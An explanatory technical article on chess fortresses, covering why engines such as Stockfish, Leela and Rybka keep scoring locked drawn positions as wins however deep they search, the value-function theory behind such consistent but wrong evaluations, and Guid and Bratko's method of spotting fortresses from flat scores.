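# Wrong evaluations that deeper search does not correct: chess fortresses and AI agents

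## How a chess engine scores a position, and what a fortress is

A fortress is a chess position in which one side is ahead by a rook or more but cannot win, because its pieces cannot get through the other side's barrier. The defender moves a king or bishop back and forth behind the barrier until the game ends in a draw. Chess engines, which analyse positions and play far better than any human, often score a fortress as an easy win for the stronger side, and the score may not change however long they run.

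A game between Arshak Petrosian and Hazai at Schilde in 1970 shows how a fortress can arise. Black was about to lose a pawn, and probably the game, and moved the queen to a square where a white knight could take it. White took the queen, and Black recaptured with a pawn. Three moves later, the two sides' pawns were locked together across the whole board. White had a queen against a bishop but no way to break through, and the players agreed to a draw after some more moves. Guid and Bratko (2012) report in *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* that all the leading programs of the time also took the queen, and that their scores for White stayed high afterwards.

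In most fortresses, the stronger side's pawns are stuck and cannot force a breakthrough, its king has no route into the defender's position, and the defender always has a harmless move. The defender needs that move because chess players may not pass, and many endgames are lost only because every available move opens the barrier. In one of the smallest fortresses, the defending king sits in a corner against a king, a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board. If the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to the corner, it can never drive the king out, and the king can step in and out of the corner indefinitely.

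Fortresses have no agreed formal definition. In *Formal definition of fortresses*, the grandmaster Steingrimsson asked a forum of engine programmers whether anyone had one. H. G. Muller replied with a working rule for endgames whose exact results are known. Under his rule, a fortress is any position where the weaker side can draw without perpetual check and without winning material back by force. In other positions, experts have to judge whether there is a fortress, and they have sometimes been wrong. In a 1959 game, Whitaker gave up a rook for a knight and announced that the remaining position was a fortress, but computers later found a forced win in 19 moves.

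### The evaluator and the search

A chess engine has two parts, an evaluator and a search. The evaluator, or value function, estimates from a single position how the game will end. Its score for a position, with no look-ahead, is called the static evaluation. The search plays out possible moves and replies and applies the evaluator to the positions that result. Human experts used to write evaluators by hand, as formulas based on factors such as material and king safety. According to *Diversifying AI* (2023), almost all modern engines use a neural network instead.

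The simplest search is minimax. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, leading to positions with static evaluations of +3 and +1 (positive numbers favour White). Black will pick the second, so A is worth +1. Black's first reply to B leads to −2, so B is worth at most −2 to White. White therefore plays A, and the starting position gets a backed-up value of +1. The search can skip Black's other replies to B, because none of them could make B better than A. Alpha-beta search skips such branches and gives the same answer as full minimax with much less computation.

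Engines measure search depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The depth at which the search stops and the engine uses its evaluator is called the search horizon. Unless a line ends in mate or a draw before the horizon, the score an alpha-beta search returns is the static evaluation of one position, carried back up the tree. A deeper search may therefore not correct a wrong score, because the evaluator may make the same error in later positions.

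Stockfish, the open-source engine that has dominated computer chess for years, uses alpha-beta search. According to its documentation, a complete search can reach only about depth 8 to 10, because each position offers 20 to 40 moves. To search deeper, Stockfish also drops or shortens lines that only look poor. At depth 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per ply. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that plain minimax would find.

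All this requires a very fast evaluator. In August 2020 the Stockfish developers added one called NNUE, an "efficiently updatable neural network" that programmers of shogi (Japanese chess) had used first. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the program recomputes only the part of the network they affect. One evaluation takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. On the largest machines, Stockfish 18 (2026) searches over 500 million positions a second.

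AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, took another route, with a large network and a much smaller search. DeepMind did not release the program, as *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) recounts, and volunteers built an open version, Leela Chess Zero, or Leela for short. Its network has two outputs. The value is the evaluation proper, and the policy is a probability for each legal move, a first guess at what deserves attention. The search that uses them is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree one position at a time, and at each step down the tree it follows the move *a* with the largest

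Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average value found so far after the move, P(a) is the probability the policy gives the move, N counts the visits to the position, n(a) counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high policy probability and few visits. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once and includes the resulting value in the average for every position on the path. Monte Carlo tree search therefore averages many evaluations, while alpha-beta passes a single one up the tree, but averaging doesn't remove the error if the evaluations are all wrong in the same direction.

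In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a recent Leela network with 191 million parameters. An older network of about that size ran roughly 20,000 simulations a second on their graphics cards. The hardware differs too much for a strict comparison with Stockfish's 500 million a second, but the gap gives an idea of how much longer Leela takes over each position. Both designs work, and Leela has beaten Stockfish in several tournaments using networks of this newer type.

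The two are also not fully independent, because Stockfish 19's developers (2026) trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network. A blind spot in Leela's evaluator could in principle carry over to Stockfish's.

### What the numbers mean

Engines traditionally gave scores in pawns, so +1 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, a Stockfish score of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 has meant an almost certain draw.

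The developers set the scale by fitting a curve to the results of Stockfish's games against itself. Robert Nurnberg refitted it on 1 September 2026 with 109 million positions from about 2 million games; NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records the figures. For a score x, the chance of a win is

W(x) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/s)),

with s about 0.199 for a position in which roughly three quarters of the material is still on the board. The chance of a loss is W(−x), and the rest is the chance of a draw. At x = 0 that makes 98.7% draws. At x = 1 the chance of a win is 50% by construction, and at x = 2 it is already 99.3%. So when an engine scores a fortress at +5, the number stands for practical certainty, and the right number would have been zero.

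Since July 2019, Leela's networks have reported the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. An output of 395, 324 and 281, for example, means a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss. According to LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), AlphaZero and the early versions of Leela gave only an expected score, which counted a draw as half a win. An expected score of one half can describe either a dead draw or a wild position that either side may win. If a network evaluates a fortress correctly, its draw figure should be high.

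Such percentages are reliable to the extent that they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If a well-calibrated evaluator gives one side a 70% chance of winning in each of many positions, that side wins about 70% of them. Stockfish's fit makes its percentages calibrated on average over the positions that occur in its own games, but does not guarantee calibration for a rare kind of position. Suppose that out of 10,000 positions scored at +5, ten are fortresses and the rest are wins. The evaluator is right 99.9% of the time and its calibration looks excellent, even though it is badly wrong about all ten fortresses.

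The game results may hide some of these errors. In *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a 2020 forum discussion, Feh pointed out that Stockfish's testing system stopped a game and recorded a win once the score had stayed at four pawns for a few plies. Some of those games would have ended in a draw if the engines had played on. A fortress that the engine wrongly scored as clearly winning would then be recorded as a win, and the fit would treat that score as correct.

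### Draws by rule, and exact results

A fortress ends in a draw because the rules limit how long the stronger side can keep trying to win. Under the laws of FIDE, the international chess federation, a player may claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, or when each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. If nobody claims, the game is automatically drawn when the position occurs for the fifth time, or after 75 such moves by each side.

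Engines keep a no-progress counter, the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, and score the position as drawn when it reaches 100. If a search starts with the counter near zero, that draw is nearly 100 plies away, and the stronger side can usually delay it further by pushing a pawn or giving up a piece. Leela's network receives the counter and markers for repeated positions as inputs, but Monroe and colleagues found in early experiments that these extra inputs made no noticeable difference to performance.

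An engine doesn't need to estimate the score of a position with few pieces if it can look up the result in a tablebase. This is a database of exact results, which a computer builds by working backwards from every possible checkmate. If a position is in the tablebase, the engine can look up whether it is a fortress. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the free chess site Lichess, announced the first free set for all positions with up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns. In February 2026, Lichess' *Op1* added a large share of the eight-piece positions that occur in practice, which take up 63 tebibytes. Tablebases grow too large to cover positions with far more than eight pieces, which include the fortress from Schilde, with its two chains of pawns, and many of the other fortresses that trouble engines.

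Tablebases have also corrected human theory by showing that two bishops usually beat a knight. Players had thought for more than a century that the knight could hold a draw by forming a fortress in one corner after another. The bishops' win can take 66 moves, so the defender may still draw under the fifty-move rule.

### How much a fortress costs in rating points

Developers judge a change to an engine mainly by Elo, a scale of playing strength on which the difference D between two ratings predicts the score of a match. The stronger side's expected share of the points, with a draw counting half, is

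E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In one 2,000-game match that Monroe and colleagues ran between two versions of Leela, the new network won 846 games, lost 223 and drew 931. It scored 65.6% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of 112 Elo.

Rare errors barely affect an engine's Elo rating. If an engine loses half a point because of a fortress in one game out of every thousand, its score falls by 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point between equal opponents. When the Stockfish developers tested NNUE over 60,000 games, the margin of error was 2.1 Elo points. A patch that fixed the problem completely could show no gain in a test of that size, and it might show a loss if it slowed the engine even slightly.

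### A wrong score, a wrong move and a lost result

A wrong score does not always lead to a wrong move. Datta's newspaper column *CHESS#1244* describes a position by the mathematician Roger Penrose in which Black is far ahead but the pawns are completely locked. Engines score it as won for Black, but Datta writes that an engine defending as White finds the right moves and draws, even while scoring its own position as losing.

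An engine can choose the right move even when its scores are badly off, because it picks a move by comparing scores. An error of the same size in every option leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't affect the choice. For example, if quiet king moves all score −7 and the move that opens the barrier is scored as losing to checkmate, the engine makes a king move.

A scoring error does harm when it affects some options and not others. At Schilde, White could win slowly by bringing the king and knight round to capture the pawn on the edge of the board. The programs that Guid and Bratko describe preferred to take the queen, which turned the win into a draw, because they scored the resulting position far above its true value.

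Even then the result depends on the opponent. Black still had to find the moves that locked the pawns, and a weaker player might have missed them and lost. The same thing happens between engines, as when Leela held a fortress against Stockfish. Someone who counts only game results will miss most wrong scores, because the defender was going to play the right moves anyway or the opponent failed to exploit the mistake. But people who use an engine to analyse a position often want only the score, and a draw reported as a win is an error whether or not anyone plays the game out.

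## Why searching deeper can leave the error in place

A search improves on the evaluator only when it reaches positions that the evaluator scores more accurately than the starting position, or positions where the rules settle the result. In a fortress, it may reach neither kind. The stronger side can move its queen in front of the barrier for dozens of moves, and if the evaluator scores every such position at about +5, the search also returns about +5. A short proof shows when this must happen.

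### A floor under the backed-up value

Call the side ahead in material the attacker, and count all scores from its point of view. Suppose there is a set S of positions, each of which the evaluator scores at v or more, and the attacker can keep the game inside S. This means that when the attacker is to move, at least one move leads to another position in S, and when the defender is to move, every move does. Let M(p, d) be the value that minimax returns for position p after a full-width search to depth d, which examines every legal move. Then, for every position p in S,

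M(p, d) ≥ v,

as long as the search is too shallow to reach a checkmate, a stalemate or a draw by rule.

The proof is by induction on the depth. At depth 0 there is no look-ahead, so M(p, 0) is the static evaluation of p, which is at least v. Suppose the claim holds at depth d − 1. If the attacker is to move in p, minimax takes the largest value among the moves. At least one move stays in S, where the value is at least v, so the largest is at least v. If the defender is to move, minimax takes the smallest value. Every move stays in S, so all the values, including the smallest, are at least v. The claim therefore holds at depth d, and so at every depth.

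In a fortress where v is +5, a search to depth 10, 40 or 90 returns at least +5. By the same argument, if the defender can keep the game among positions scored at w or less, the search returns at most w. When v and w are close together, the score hardly changes with depth, and Guid and Bratko measured nearly flat scores in real engines. A flat score doesn't prove an error, because the score can also stay flat when the attacker really is winning.

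The result also holds for alpha-beta search, and for engines that skip some moves and search some lines less deeply, provided these engines always keep a move for the attacker that stays in S. Leaving out defender's moves can only raise the score.

An evaluator that is wrong about only a few positions in a fortress can still mislead a deep search. Suppose it correctly gives 0 to most positions but wrongly gives +3 when the queen stands on one of a few squares near the defender's king. If the attacker can bring the queen there and shuffle between those squares, a deep search finds that route and returns +3. A shallow search that starts with the queen too far away to reach those squares returns the correct 0.

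Researchers have known since the 1980s that deeper minimax search can lead to worse decisions in some artificial games, a problem called lookahead pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that Monte Carlo tree search can suffer from it too. According to earlier work they describe, the problem is worst when neighbouring positions have unrelated true values. In a fortress, by contrast, neighbouring positions nearly all have the same true value and the evaluator makes nearly the same mistake about them, so deeper search usually leaves the score where it is instead of making it worse.

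To check their model against real chess, Nguyen and Ramanujan needed the true results of thousands of positions. They used evaluations from 20-ply Stockfish searches instead, which they admitted was not ideal. If their sample contained a fortress that Stockfish scored as a win, they would have recorded it as a win.

### Averages of wrong values

In Monte Carlo tree search, a move's score is an average of the network's values, so if all those values are at least v, the score is too. The search also tries moves that leave S, such as giving up the queen for a pawn, and their low values pull the average down. But a move with a low average gets a shrinking share of the visits, so this effect fades as the search continues.

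Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, proved a limit on the error that remains. For a version of the search with a tree of fixed depth H, the expected error after n simulations is at most

γ^H · ε + (a term that shrinks at best like 1/√n).

Here ε is the evaluator's largest error, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step it is delayed. More simulations don't change γ^H · ε, but a deeper tree makes it smaller. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of H = 40, it is 67% of ε.

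Chess has no such discount, since a win counts for one point however long it takes. This corresponds to γ = 1, so γ^H is 1 at every depth. The theorem covers a single decision-maker with a discount, so it doesn't strictly apply to chess, and it gives only an upper limit on the error. Still, like the minimax result, it doesn't guarantee that greater depth alone reduces the error when there is no discount.

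There are also proofs that Monte Carlo tree search finds the best move if it runs for ever, although Shah and colleagues found a gap in the original proof and had to modify the algorithm to close the gap. These proofs are little help in a fortress, because the tree would have to grow until it reached actual draws. Nguyen and Ramanujan note that, in the worst case, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

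### The cost of searching to the fifty-move draw

The floor under the score can give way once the search reaches the fifty-move draw, which is 100 plies away when the no-progress counter is at zero. How long that takes depends on the effective branching factor, the number b for which

positions searched = b^depth.

*Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), a copy of Stockfish's documentation, defines b so that a search to depth d covers b^d positions. If b is 1.5, a search to depth 100 would cover 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, positions. At Stockfish 18's top speed of 500 million positions a second, that would take 26 years.

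The estimate is very sensitive to b. The search would take nine and a half days with b = 1.4, but 57 billion years with b = 1.86, the average that a forum poster measured for the older engine Houdini 3 in *Branching Factor of top engines*. These figures understate the work because, as another poster in the thread pointed out, a low b comes mostly from searching many moves less deeply. An engine that reports depth 100 has followed only some of its lines that far, and the attacker's score falls to zero only when all the attacker's tries have failed.

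Repetition checks can shorten the search. Engines usually score a position as drawn as soon as it repeats within a line, without waiting for the third occurrence. If the attacker moves the queen back and forth, the search finds a draw after four plies. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep reaching new positions, which soon run out if only a few squares are available. But a queen with 30 squares and a king with 20 can stand in about 600 different arrangements, and the attacker needs only about 50 of them to reach the fifty-move limit without repeating.

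Stored results could in principle help much more. An engine keeps a table of positions it has already searched, so that it doesn't search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. Suppose the defender in this example has four possible arrangements. With either side to move, that makes 4,800 positions, or 480,000 combinations of position and counter value. An engine could work through all of them in a fraction of a second.

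Transposition tables usually ignore the fifty-move counter or record it only roughly, because otherwise the engine would find far fewer matches. The engine may then store a score of +5 with 90 plies left before the draw and reuse it when only five are left. The attacker can also reach many positions outside the 4,800 by pushing pawns and giving up pieces.

Pruning saves less than usual once the search is deep enough to reach the draw. Engines search moves late in the list less deeply, and these shallower searches end before the draw and still return +5. When such a move scores higher than the best one so far, the engine normally searches it again at full depth. So once the engine finds that one shuffling move only draws, all the others look better and need a full search too.

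An attacker with one spare pawn move can keep the draw almost 200 plies away, because a pawn move restarts the fifty-move count. With a branching factor of b = 1.5, searching the second hundred plies multiplies the work by another 4 × 10^17.

During a game, the draw does come closer. After 80 plies without a capture or pawn move, it is only 20 plies away. Searching that far takes about 1.5^20, or 3,300, positions, so the engine finds the draw almost at once. It also finds that a pawn move would avoid the draw, and if the evaluator still gives +4 after that move, the engine will choose it even if it ruins the attacker's position.

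### Errors that deeper search does correct

Programmers call this kind of delay the horizon effect. In the usual example, an engine is about to lose a trapped bishop and sacrifices pawns to make small threats that the opponent must answer. Each threat delays the loss by two plies, until the loss lies beyond the search horizon and the engine scores the position as if the bishop were safe. A deeper search corrects the mistake, because the opponent can force the loss within a limited number of moves.

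Plaskett's puzzle shows how large such an error can be. The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen created the position around 1970, and the grandmaster James Plaskett showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. Black has more material, but White wins by giving up a knight and then a newly promoted queen. White's bishop then repeatedly threatens mate, and Black can only delay it, partly by promoting two pawns to knights.

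Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2022), in *Chess AI*, gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 and Leela. At depth 30, Stockfish scored the move it ranked best for White at −3.62, and the winning move was not among its top five. At depth 39 it ranked the winning move first, with an average score of +5.44 over five runs. The original puzzle has a flaw that lets Black avoid the checkmate, so they also tested a corrected version. In that version, Stockfish found the forced mate, 29 plies long, at a reported depth of about 40, after searching about 1.9 billion positions. In an earlier version of the paper, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) timed a similar search at 24 minutes on an ordinary processor.

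Stockfish needed the extra depth because it reduces the search depth for some moves. The key move is a bishop check that lets Black take a knight, and the engine probably placed it near the end of its move list and searched it less deeply than other moves.

Leela failed to find the mate after searching 60 million positions, although Maharaj and colleagues estimate that it had 34 times as much computing power as Stockfish, judged by what is normal in engine tournaments. It failed because it spent 92% of its search on a different first move and only 0.36% on the winning one, which its policy gave a probability of 7.4%. When the researchers played the winning move for it, Leela found the mate after about 5.5 million positions, while Stockfish needed around 500 million from the same point.

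The puzzle doesn't meet the minimax result's condition for a fixed score. Black has the better score but can't keep the game in positions that the evaluator scores in Black's favor, because White can force checkmate within 29 plies. In a fortress, the side with the better score can stay in positions scored in its favor until a draw rule applies. A user who sees only a score of −3.62 at depth 30 can't tell which case it is.

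### A value function can be consistent and wrong

A similar problem can affect training. Many learning programs adjust the evaluator by comparing its values for successive states. If V is the value function, s′ is the state after s and r is the reward on the way, the values should satisfy the Bellman equation,

V(s) = r + γ · V(s′).

Training is meant to reduce the temporal-difference error, which is the difference between V(s), the value of the current position, and r + γV(s′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next position. On a cycle with no reward and no discount, r is 0 and γ is 1, so the error is zero whenever V(s) = V(s′), which holds if every position has the same value, whatever that value is. If the evaluator gives every position in a fortress a 95% chance of winning, the temporal-difference error between them is zero and training has nothing to correct.

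*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) gives a three-state example in which this leads to a wrong choice. From the starting state, one action leads to success, with a value of 1. The other leads to a state that loops back to itself forever without reward, so its true value is 0. But any value satisfies that state's Bellman equation, which only sets the value equal to itself. If training happens to give the state a value of 2, the program chooses the useless loop over success. White's capture of the queen at Schilde was the same kind of mistake, since it gave up a slow win for a fortress with a higher score.

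The wrong values can differ between states. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes two states where staying has a cost of 0 and switching has a cost of 1. Both states have a true value of 0, but any other pair of values that differ by at most 1 also satisfies the Bellman equation.

If the Bellman equation holds for every state, a discount γ below 1 leaves only one solution. But values can be far off even when the error in the equation is small. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) considers an evaluator that is too high by exactly 1 everywhere. Its Bellman error, the average temporal-difference error, is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99, because most of the mistake cancels between the two sides of the equation. If the evaluator is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the values are just as wrong, but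 the typical Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger.

Fujimoto and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated robots. They compared a training method that minimised the Bellman error directly with one that repeatedly fitted the evaluator to targets from an earlier copy of itself. In the hardest test with a simulated humanoid, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, against 484 for the other. Yet the direct method's values were off by 63% of the average true value, and the other method's by only 10%. The Bellman error was more useful for comparing evaluators trained by the same method on data from the policy they were evaluating, where it tended to rise and fall with the real error.

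They also proved that if the training data lack a relevant step, infinitely many wrong value functions can fit the remaining steps perfectly. In a fortress, the relevant step is the one from the last shuffling move to the draw. If a testing system stops a game early because the score is high, that step never enters the data.

Training on search scores doesn't supply the missing fact that a fortress is a draw, either. According to Maharaj and colleagues, Stockfish's first neural network learned to predict the scores that its older, hand-written evaluator gave after a search of moderate depth. Those scores can contain the same error, because minimax search derives them from the older evaluator's judgments. AlphaZero trained on the results of games played to the end, which do include the draw.

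### End components and deflation

Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove that systems behave correctly, have found a way around the same difficulty. They often model a system as a game between a controller and its environment. One player, Maximizer, tries to reach a target, and the other, Minimizer, tries to prevent this. The value of a state is the probability that Maximizer succeeds when both play optimally.

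Value iteration, a standard method, starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly updates each state from its neighbours. If the guesses start at 0 everywhere except at the target, the values rise towards the correct ones, but the method doesn't show how far off they still are. *Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Kelmendi, Krämer and colleagues, 2018) points out that existing tools stopped when the values had almost stopped changing, and that the results could be arbitrarily wrong. Trusting a chess score because it has settled carries the same risk.

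A second calculation that works down from 1 would give an upper limit, and the gap between the two would show the possible error. But the upper values can get stuck in an end component, a set of states in which the players can keep the game forever.

In one example, state p leads only to state q. From q, Maximizer can go back to p or gamble. The gamble has three equally likely results: success (worth 1), failure (worth 0) or another turn at q. The true value of both states is 1/2. If the program starts by estimating both at 1, the gamble appears to be worth (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3, while going back to p appears to be worth 1. Maximizer therefore goes back, and the estimate for q stays at 1. The estimate for p depends only on q, so it also stays at 1, however often the program repeats the update.

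Kelmendi and colleagues proved that, inside an end component, any constant value between the values of the two players' best exits satisfies the equations. In a fortress, the attacker's best exit leads at most to a draw, so the attacker's chance of winning there is 0. The defender's only exits open the barrier and lose, so the attacker's chance there is 1. Any constant value from 0 to 1 therefore satisfies the equations.

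Their remedy is deflation. Maximizer gains nothing by staying in an end component forever, so no state in it can be worth more than Maximizer's best way out. In the example, the program lowers both p and q to 2/3, the current value of the gamble. The next two rounds give 5/9 and 14/27, and the values approach 1/2. With two players, different parts of an end component can have different values, so the program has to find the right smaller groups of states and lower each group's values separately. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (2019) extends the idea to games in which both players move at the same time. In its worked example, one deflation lowers the values of two states from 1 to their true value of 0.4.

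The time the guarantees add depends on how many such groups the model has. On a model with 62,245 states and only one group, Kelmendi and colleagues' method took 8 seconds, the same as the standard tool without guarantees. On another with 34,954 states and 17,477 groups, it took 59 seconds, compared with 6 for the standard tool. A variant that explored only the states it needed took 4 seconds.

Chess is harder because an engine can't list all the positions involved. To deflate a fortress, it would have to find the positions the attacker can shuffle between and then determine the value of every way out. Those values normally come from the same evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly gives +4 to a position after the attacker has sacrificed a rook, deflation lowers the fortress's value only to +4.

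Tablebases avoid the problem because they start from proved results. The program that builds one first marks every checkmate. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position already marked as lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position marked as won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark nothing more, then counts the remaining positions as draws, including fortresses, where the attacker has no proved win. This is like value iteration from below, run to convergence.

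An engine that applied the same rule during a normal search would score every position as drawn unless it had found a forced checkmate. It would never score a fortress as a win. But in most positions checkmate is far beyond the search horizon, so the engine would score nearly every move as a draw and have no basis for choosing between them.

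## Rybka and Houdini on twelve textbook fortresses

Guid and Bratko proposed spotting fortresses by watching how an engine's score changes as it searches deeper. Engines search to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and print a score each time, so any analysis already produces the scores needed. The method doesn't require changing the engine or listing every position in the fortress, which a person analysing a game can't do.

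An evaluator that gave every won position the same score would be correct, but an engine couldn't use it to distinguish a move that brings the win closer from one that only keeps the win available. A useful evaluator therefore gives higher scores as the win approaches. A deeper search reaches positions nearer the end, so the backed-up value of a won position should rise with depth. In a fortress, the attacker can't make progress, so the value should stay high but stop rising. Several moves should also get almost the same score, because they all lead to the same shuffling.

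The main example is the fortress from Schilde, which comes from a textbook, *Dvoretsky's Endgame Manual*. After White takes the queen and Black recaptures, White has to push a pawn to h4 at once, or Black closes that side of the board. Black captures the pawn, then gives a pawn back on h3, and when White takes it, Black advances another pawn to h4 and fills the last gap. Rybka, one of the two engines tested, scored the locked position between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20, so eighteen extra plies changed the score by at most 0.06 pawns. White is the side ahead, so the minus sign must be a convention.

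In a simpler fortress from the same book, Rybka's five best moves had practically equal scores from depth 9 on. At depth 20, those five moves and several others had exactly equal scores.

At Schilde the warning comes late, because White has already lost the chance to win by the time the pawns lock. A person could get the warning earlier by playing out the capture on an analysis board and checking the scores. In the doctoral thesis *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, Guid (2010) writes that the scores would have kept rising if the engines had followed Dvoretsky's slow winning plan instead.

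### Twelve fortresses and no wins

Guid and Bratko chose 12 positions that Dvoretsky's book identifies as fortresses. They searched each one with Rybka 3 and Houdini 1.5a, two of the strongest engines of the time, to every depth from 2 to 20. In all 12, both engines' scores stayed practically the same from some depth on, although Houdini's fluctuated slightly. Guid had earlier found the same pattern with Rybka in 20 fortresses from the book. Guid and Bratko repeated the test with Stockfish 8 in a follow-up paper, *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017), but still called fortress detection an unsolved task.

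Every position in the 2012 experiment was a fortress, so a method that called every chess position a fortress would also have got 12 out of 12. For contrast, the researchers pointed to the rising scores in a single winning line. With only 12 positions, a method that misses one fortress in five would still catch them all about 7% of the time. The researchers also didn't say how small a change counts as "practically the same", or from what depth to start measuring. They left a more precise algorithm and a larger trial to future work.

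The lack of won positions matters most, because real fortresses are rare. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 positions scored at +5 are fortresses. If flat scores picked out all ten but also appeared in 5% of the wins, there would be about 500 false alarms, and only about one warning in 50 would be right.

### How the score behaves in won positions

Part of the comparison comes from Guid's thesis, in which Rybka and an older engine, Crafty, searched more than 40,000 positions from world championship matches to every depth from 2 to 12. For the 2,133 positions that Rybka scored at +2 or more at depth 12, the average score rose from 2.49 at depth 3 to 3.75 at depth 12. For the 6,203 positions in Crafty's corresponding group, it rose from 2.64 to 3.68. For positions that Rybka scored between 0 and +1 at depth 12, the average barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.30.

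These figures probably exaggerate the rise, because Guid sorted the positions by their scores at the greatest depth. The winning group therefore includes positions whose scores happened to jump at the last few depths, and leaves out those that looked won at depth 3 and then fell back. The group's average would rise with depth even if scores only fluctuated at random.

Choosing positions by a shallow score can produce the opposite trend, with scores falling as the search deepens. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) looked at starting positions in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Stockfish 17.1's top scores dropped to about +1.16 at depth 15, and its highest score at depth 30 was +0.81. None of the top three positions at depth 10 was in the top three at depth 20 or beyond. These are opening positions, so they don't show that the scores of won positions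 fail to rise. A fairer test would choose won positions using known results, such as those from a tablebase, and match them to the fortresses in material and score.

An average is also a poor guide to a single position. Guid gives an example from the 1954 world championship match, in which Botvinnik, playing White against Smyslov, had a winning pawn advance and won the game five moves later. Crafty's score for the advance was 2.77 at depth 7, 2.72 at depth 10 and 4.54 at depth 17. Anyone who stopped at depth 10 would have seen no rise in the score.

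### Searching every move for a breakthrough

A flat score can also mean that the engine has missed a way through. Guid and Bratko show a position, again from Dvoretsky, in which White seems unable to pass Black's barrier. The scores of the engine's top moves barely change up to depth 20. Yet White can win by pushing a pawn to g4 and then another to f5, sacrificing two of its three remaining pawns.

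In its normal mode, Rybka didn't recommend the push to g4 even at depth 30. The push loses material, so it starts with a low score, and an ordinary search only has to show that it is no better than the best move found so far. When the researchers set Rybka to calculate an exact score for every legal move, it ranked the push first from depth 17.

The push's score was already rising between depths 2 and 10, while it was still below those of the quiet moves. The researchers therefore suggest that when the main score has gone flat, one should score every legal move to a moderate depth and search further a move whose score keeps rising, even if it is low. When they searched Black's two best replies to the push further, White's scores kept rising and eventually passed those of the moves the engine had preferred.

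This check takes extra computing time. On a 1.83 GHz computer, Rybka needed just under 10 seconds to score every move in the position to depth 12. The time grows quickly with depth, and the researchers thought that searching every move exactly would often be impractical in a tournament game. They recommended the method for correspondence chess, where players have much more time, and for composing chess problems.

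The procedure works best when the breakthrough is the next move. If the attacker first has to bring a piece to the right square, the sacrifice isn't legal yet, and the preparatory move's score will rise only if the search beyond it finds the sacrifice.

### Flat scores in won positions

The signal can fail even in king and rook against king, an ending that beginners learn to win. Guid and Bratko found that Rybka 2.1c, the top-rated engine of 2006, scored every winning position in this ending at exactly 4.92 at any depth from 4 up, unless it could see the checkmate. Many moves also tied, so the ending showed both signs of a fortress.

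The flat score did reveal a weakness in the engine, whose evaluator couldn't guide it towards the win. The engine played 100 games against perfect defence from positions where checkmate was 16 moves away. When it searched 10 plies ahead, it failed to win 19 games within the fifty-move limit, and its wins took 32 moves on average. When it searched only 2 plies ahead, where the scores still varied, it won every game. So a flat score can appear whether or not a win exists. Later versions of Rybka didn't have this weakness.

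In *Idea for recognizing fortress/encouraging progress*, a thread on a forum of engine programmers, OneTrickPony posted a position with pawns locked across the whole board. Black is ahead by a queen and two rooks and can win by giving up the queen to open the position. Houdini did nothing instead, because it scored the sacrifice as a lead of about 12 pawns and doing nothing as a lead of about 21. Replying to Schüle in the same thread, a programmer called Evert ran the engine Jazz on the position. Jazz's score stayed between 22.94 and 23.11 from depth 1 to depth 20, and the engine never chose the sacrifice.

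Evert then changed the evaluator to cut the score sharply when most of the pawns were blocked. Jazz now preferred the sacrifice at depth 1, and its score rose from 3.54 at that depth to 13.28 at depth 20. Schüle pointed out that the same position without the queen would be a draw. Black would still be two rooks ahead, and an ordinary evaluator would probably give that draw a flat score too.

Flat scores also occur when nothing is blocked. In 2019, a development version of Stockfish searched the normal starting position with Black's queen removed. Its score was 13.30 at depth 1, 13.45 at depth 37 and 13.44 at depth 44, which it reached after more than an hour and 15.7 billion positions. The first move it rated best changed among six candidates with nearly equal scores, which is the second sign of a fortress. White should win easily, but little can be captured by force at the start of a game,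 and the search spent most of its depth on ordinary developing moves.

| Position | Engine | Depths | Range of scores | Result with best play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked position from Schilde | Rybka | 2–20 | 6.74 to 6.80 | Draw |
| King and rook against king | Rybka 2.1c | 4 and above | 4.92 | Win |
| Locked pawns, winning queen sacrifice | Jazz | 1–20 | 22.94 to 23.11 | Win |
| Starting position without Black's queen | Stockfish (2019) | 1–37 | 13.26 to 13.45 | Almost certainly a win |
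| Botvinnik–Smyslov, 1954 | Crafty | 7–17 | 2.47 to 4.54 | Win |

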